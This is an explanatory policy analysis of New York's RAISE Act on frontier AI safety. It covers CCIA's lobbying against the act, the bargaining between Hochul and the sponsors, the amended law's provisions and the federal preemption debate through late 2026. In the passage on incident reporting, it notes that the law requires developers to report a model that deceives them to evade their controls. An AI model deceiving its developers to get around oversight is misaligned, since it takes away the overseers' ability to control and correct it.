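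New York's law still differed from California's. It kept the 72-hour reporting deadline, and its maximum penalty for repeat violations is $3 million, compared with California's $1 million. New York also created an office that can add transparency requirements by regulation, so the two states' rules could diverge further without another vote in either legislature.

A larger difference arose on 6 July 2026, when Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which requires independent audits of developers' safety practices. No other US jurisdiction requires them, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). CCIA had argued in its October article that such audits would create "inflexible compliance costs without increasing safety", so here it can fairly say that Illinois imposed a cost that the other two states had avoided.

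Still, a developer can comply with all three laws at once, though meeting their combined requirements costs more. A company that reports an incident within 72 hours has also met a 15-day deadline, and an audit for Illinois does not break any rule in New York. The GW centre says the three laws appear to be a coordinated set. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, finds that all three centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

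Similar rules across states do less to answer the coalition's original complaint about a de facto national regulator. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argued that California, New York and Illinois were more likely to set a national standard than to create a 50-state patchwork, and presented this as reassuring. The letter McMillan signed treats the same outcome as a threat to democratic accountability, because a few states would be making rules for everyone. That objection gets stronger as the states' rules become more alike. It is a better argument for a federal law than the patchwork argument, but it doesn't justify leaving frontier AI unregulated until Congress passes one.

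### Preemption in late 2026

As of 29 November 2026, no federal statute overrode the states' frontier AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The administration had tried to override state AI laws by other means. In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly preempt some of them. EPIC, a privacy group, says the commission lacks the power to do this.

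In April, the Justice Department's task force intervened in xAI's suit against Colorado's AI Act, which addresses discrimination rather than frontier safety. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) counts the result as the task force's first win because the court blocked enforcement. But Colorado's attorney general had already agreed to pause enforcement, and the state replaced the law in May. The case therefore did little to settle whether the federal government can defeat a law like New York's.

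In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June. It paired federal rules for frontier models with a three-year preemption clause, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In July they followed it with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. Despite the word "new", the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names laws already on the books as the clause's targets, namely the RAISE Act, SB 53 and the Illinois law.

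The FRONTIER Act would set a single, demanding national standard for developers. Large developers would need an annual independent audit, a requirement that New York's legislature dropped from the RAISE Act before passing it. Breaking the transparency or auditing rules could cost a developer up to $1 million per violation per day. The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and violating that order could bring fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. The bill might suit a company that objected only to differences between states, but a company that objected to audits and heavy penalties would be better off under New York's final law.

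The bill's effect on New York may also change. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. On 19 November, Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that protect the public more than the federal law does. Broadband Breakfast notes that someone would still have to decide which laws count as more protective. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January, so developers will almost certainly have to start complying with it before Congress settles the question.

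## What part did CCIA play in the veto and amendment fight?

CCIA's visible part in the fight was small. It asked Hochul for a veto on 13 June 2025, publicised the request four days later, and published an article in October comparing the bill with California's law. In November, CCIA (2025) highlighted New York in a report on state AI bills. Reporters documented large spending by other opponents but gave no figure for CCIA. The senator who negotiated with Hochul blamed venture capital firms and industry groups for the pressure, without naming CCIA. The final law dropped much of what CCIA had complained about, but that doesn't show that CCIA caused the changes.

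### Who wanted a veto?

NetChoice asked for a veto on the day CCIA issued its press release. Hedger (2025), in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, made the same central argument as CCIA, that the people who misuse a model are responsible for the misuse. But Hedger addressed the bill as passed, quoting wording such as "reasonably foreseeable", and did not mention liability waivers. Hedger also argued that the bill's standards were too vague to follow, and that making companies describe the harms of their products might violate the First Amendment.

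The Chamber of Progress also wrote to Hochul, according to Transformer, saying that the bill lacked "a clear policy rationale". The position of Tech:NYC, which represents New York's technology companies, is less clear. It lobbied against the bill, but sources told Lapowsky (*New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*) that it preferred some of the bill's language to California's. That sounds more like a group seeking amendments than a veto.

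Bloomberg Government's *NY Gov. Hochul Pressed by Industry to Block Tech Safety Bills* (2025) reported in June that technology groups wanted vetoes of the RAISE Act, a health data bill, and a bill on warnings for social media. By August, the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator were backing what Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) called a "lobbying blitz" for a veto of the RAISE Act.

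### Who spent the money?

The best-documented spending came from the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group that Andreessen Horowitz backs. Transformer found in state records that the network signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in 2025. One firm's plan included recruiting people to "champion responsible AI" and organising online petitions. The network also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising from the start of June. Its Google ads against the RAISE Act cost almost $60,000 and appeared more than six million times. Some of the money went towards fighting other New York bills, so these sums overstate what the network spent on the RAISE Act.

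Other groups also advertised late in the year. Field (2025), *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, put the cost of one campaign by a group of technology companies and universities at between $17,000 and $25,000. In December, Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million from technology investors and executives, began advertising against Bores, who was running for Congress. One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources had a "gut reaction" that the committee had scared Hochul. The source had read Hochul's proposed changes but was guessing at her motives.

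Both sides helped Hochul raise money for her re-election. According to the San Francisco Public Press (2026), Bores co-hosted an October event that raised nearly $250,000. Hochul also raised money in San Francisco with help from Ron Conway, an investor behind Leading the Future, and Julie Samuels, the president of Tech:NYC. Hochul's spokesperson told Lapowsky that donations have no effect on government decisions.

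No comparable figure is available for CCIA. Transformer and the San Francisco Public Press traced the lobbying in some detail, but neither mentions CCIA's spending, lobbyists or meetings about the bill. New York requires clients of lobbyists to file a report if they spend, or expect to spend, more than $5,000, according to the State of New York's *Client Semi-Annual Report*. The state's lobbying database is therefore the best place to look for CCIA's total.

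Even an exact spending total might be a poor measure of CCIA's effort. Sepe is on CCIA's staff and covers the whole Northeast, so a letter from him costs little. CCIA's largest members could also lobby for themselves. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had concentrated their spending on bills like the RAISE Act.

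### How did Hochul and the sponsors bargain?

On 9 December, the day she received the bill, Hochul sent it back with the original text crossed out. The replacement text matched SB 53 nearly word for word, according to sources cited in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). One of Lapowsky's sources summed up Hochul's message as "Take it or leave it." She had until 20 December to sign or veto the bill.

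Like SB 53, her proposal used revenue to decide which developers counted as large, capped fines at $1 million, and did not ban the release of dangerous models. It also left out the passed bill's rule on distilled models, which the sponsors had included partly to reach Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. For developers already subject to SB 53, the main change would have been that New York's attorney general could also punish them. One source saw little difference between signing such a bill and vetoing it.

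The talks stalled at first, because Hochul treated the proposal as her best offer and the legislators would not accept it. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes three things the legislators then won back:

- **Faster reporting.** The passed bill's 72-hour deadline stayed, in place of the 15 days that Hochul had copied from California.
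- **Stronger wording on safety plans.** A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each risk, where California asks how it "approaches" them. A company can describe an approach in generalities. Describing what it does gives the state more to hold it to.
- **A new state office.** It oversees the law and has broader authority than its California counterpart.

The maximum fine for repeat violations also rose to $3 million. But the legislators did not get back the spending test or the ban on releasing dangerous models.

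Hochul explained her decision in a memo when she signed the bill on 19 December. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes her main criticism, that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". This is close to NetChoice's complaint about vague standards. CCIA had asked for "clear, workable rules" in its June press release, but emphasized liability much more.

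DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes Hochul's memo on what she had agreed with the legislature. She listed published safety frameworks with "standardized criteria", the 72-hour deadline and the new office. She also wrote that if a developer reports an incident involving a model modified by an unaffiliated third party, the report "may describe limitations on the frontier developer's knowledge".

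### How did CCIA's objections fare in the final law?

Bores introduced the chapter amendment on 6 January 2026, and the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives its text. The amendment repeals the entire signed act and replaces it with a new one. The table compares the two versions on points that CCIA raised or that matter to its members. Accounts of the law from November 2026 match the January text on the revenue threshold, fines, reporting deadline and registration.

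| Point | Passed bill | Amendment as introduced | Burden on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is "unreasonable" | No ban | Lighter |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Lighter |
| Harm by third parties | Counts if three conditions hold | No such rule | Lighter |
| Federal incident reporting | No provision | State may accept it instead | Lighter |
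| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, often before any harm | Within 72 hours, mostly after death or injury | Mixed |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as mass harm | 100 or more | More than 50 | Heavier |
| Registration and fees | None | Both | Heavier |
| New duties by regulation | None | State office may add them | Heavier |

CCIA gained most on liability for other people's conduct. Under the amendment, the attorney general can seek the main fines from a large developer only if the developer itself failed to publish or send a required document, made a false statement about risk, failed to report an incident, or broke its own safety framework. In the earlier example, a stranger uses an open-weight model to kill 200 people with a biological weapon. The developer would have complied with the amended law if it had published an honest assessment of that danger, followed its framework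 and reported the attack on time. The bill as passed could have punished the developer for releasing the model.

The amendment thus addresses Hochul's complaint about specificity mainly by removing the vague duties. It does not define "unreasonable risk", because nothing in the new act depends on the phrase.

The clause on models modified by unaffiliated parties is harder to trace. Hochul described it in her memo, but it does not appear in the January text. The nearest provision lets a large developer argue that another person or factor was responsible for a harm, a defence the passed bill already allowed. Even as Hochul described it, the clause would only have let a developer say what it didn't know about an incident. CCIA had complained in October that California's law did not clearly exempt developers from responsibility for such models, and Hochul's clause would not have exempted them.

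Federal equivalence is also a limited concession that covers only incident reports. The new office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting rules are at least substantially equivalent to New York's. A developer can then follow the federal rules instead, but it must send New York copies of its reports, and breaking the federal rules counts as breaking the state's. The provision reduces duplicate paperwork but is much narrower than the preemption CCIA supported in Washington.

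The sponsors' win on the reporting deadline was smaller than it looks, because the amendment changed what developers must report. The passed bill required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights within 72 hours if it had clear evidence that the theft raised the risk of catastrophe. Under the amendment, the developer must report the theft only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The San Francisco Public Press describes the new rule as applying only after harm has occurred, which is accurate with one exception. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

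Other parts of the amendment added burdens that were not in the passed bill. A large developer cannot develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement, which it must renew at least every two years. A privately held company has to list everyone who owns 5% or more of it. Large developers also share the cost of administering the law. The fine for not registering is only $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid fees. The rulemaking power probably matters more to CCIA's members, since it lets the office add reporting and publication duties.

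The legislature went against CCIA's side on one small point when it amended the bill to exempt Empire AI by name. In May 2025, the coalition had asked why the bill exempted Empire AI, which the text did not name at the time.

### Does the match show that CCIA had influence?

Hochul could have replaced the bill's text with that of California's SB 53 even if CCIA had stayed silent. Most of the changes CCIA would have welcomed, including the lower fines and the absence of a release ban, came with California's text. CCIA had not asked for that text and had opposed SB 53. According to Axios, the requests to bring the bill closer to SB 53 came from AI companies and startups. Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the result on the day Hochul signed, and the American Innovators Network thanked her for her amendments in its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*. The outcome therefore matched what several groups wanted,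 and it matched some groups' wishes more closely than CCIA's.

Better evidence of CCIA's influence would be a change that CCIA requested, that few others requested, and that California's law did not already contain. The passage on modified models in Hochul's memo comes closest, because it deals with something CCIA had criticised in SB 53. But it only loosely resembles CCIA's criticism, and many of the bill's opponents were concerned about modified models. A draft in CCIA's wording, a record of a meeting, or a negotiator's account of CCIA's role would be far more convincing, though none has come to light.

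Gounardes, the bill's sponsor, has given the most direct account of the pressure. He told the San Francisco Public Press that during the negotiations "we felt a lot of pressure from the VC [venture capital] community". He named Andreessen Horowitz and referred to industry groups in general. He had reason to blame rich outsiders for his losses, but he also took part in the negotiations. He said that Hochul's office insisted on California's approach and that he could not change its position.

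This evidence suggests that CCIA played a minor role, though it doesn't rule out a larger one. Hochul's office and the legislature negotiated in private, so a phone call from CCIA or one of its members might have left no public trace. CCIA had also joined a coalition letter against SB 53 in California, where lawmakers cut the fines and dropped mandatory audits before passing the bill. If the letter had any effect, CCIA helped shape the text that Hochul later copied. There is no direct evidence for either kind of influence.

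### What did CCIA say after the signing?

CCIA's first known comment on the signed act came in Sepe's testimony of 15 January 2026. CCIA asked legislators to work on "improvements to the existing law" before considering any more AI bills. Sepe repeated that the act made developers liable for what third parties did with their models and stopped developers from shifting this liability to users.

The claim about shifting liability was wrong under both the act Hochul signed and the pending amendment, which Bores had introduced nine days before the testimony. Neither contained the waiver clause, which the legislature had deleted seven months earlier. The claim about third parties exaggerated the signed act's rule on third-party harm and had even less basis in the amendment, which dropped that rule.

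Sepe didn't mention the amendment, even though it would replace the whole act and was the bill to comment on if CCIA wanted improvements. The request to fix the act first makes more sense as an argument against other legislation, which it could delay. Much of the rest of the testimony concerned S1169, a separate bill that would require outside audits of "high-risk" AI systems and let people opt out of such systems.

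The testimony made one good argument, that technical mandates can go out of date. Sepe said that if policymakers had written detailed privacy rules around two-factor authentication, they might have blocked passkeys, a newer way of logging in. This argument has little force against the amended RAISE Act, because each large developer writes its own safety framework and can change it, as long as it publishes any material change with a justification within 30 days.

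### What happened during the rest of 2026?

Hochul signed the amendment in March, and the state spent the autumn preparing to enforce it. DIGIT, the new office within the Department of Financial Services, got its first full-time employee in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). On 10 November it opened the portal where large developers must register by 1 January 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A week later the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The public will see little of what developers report, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. But DIGIT will publish anonymised summaries from 2028.

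Gounardes had said he would try to recover what he had lost. At the end of October, he and Assembly Member Jordan Wright introduced a much stronger bill, the RAISE Act 2.0. It would bring back a spending test, covering companies that had spent more than $1 billion on developing frontier models over three years, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). State-licensed examiners would check the developers' safety practices, and DIGIT could limit the computing power used for training when necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. Fines could reach $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, according to BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI*.

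In early November the bill was in the Senate Rules Committee. New York bills lapse at the end of each two-year session, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January if it doesn't pass before then. It is unclear whether CCIA has taken a position on the bill, but its support would be surprising because it opposed mandatory audits in May and October 2025.

CCIA also asked Hochul to veto at least two other AI bills in 2026. In CCIA's *S 9051/A 10379* (2026), dated 1 July, Sepe objected to a ban on unsafe chatbot features for minors. He argued that phrases such as "simulate companionship" were too vague and might cover tutoring or customer service tools. He also wanted the bill to protect children under 13 instead of under 18, and said it conflicted with a New York law on AI companions that took effect only the previous November.

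Hochul signed that bill on 28 October, with the age limit still at 18. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that the attorney general can sue companies that break the law, and that penalties could include shutting down a chatbot. The law takes effect on the same day as the RAISE Act.

The other request, CCIA's *A 3411* (2026), dated 25 August, concerned a bill that would require generative AI systems to warn users that their output may be inaccurate or inappropriate. Sepe pointed out that the bill set a fine of up to $1,000 for each "instance" without specifying whether that meant a session or a single prompt, and that the amended version stated no limit on total fines. CCIA had therefore checked the amendments this time. It is unclear whether Hochul has acted on the bill.
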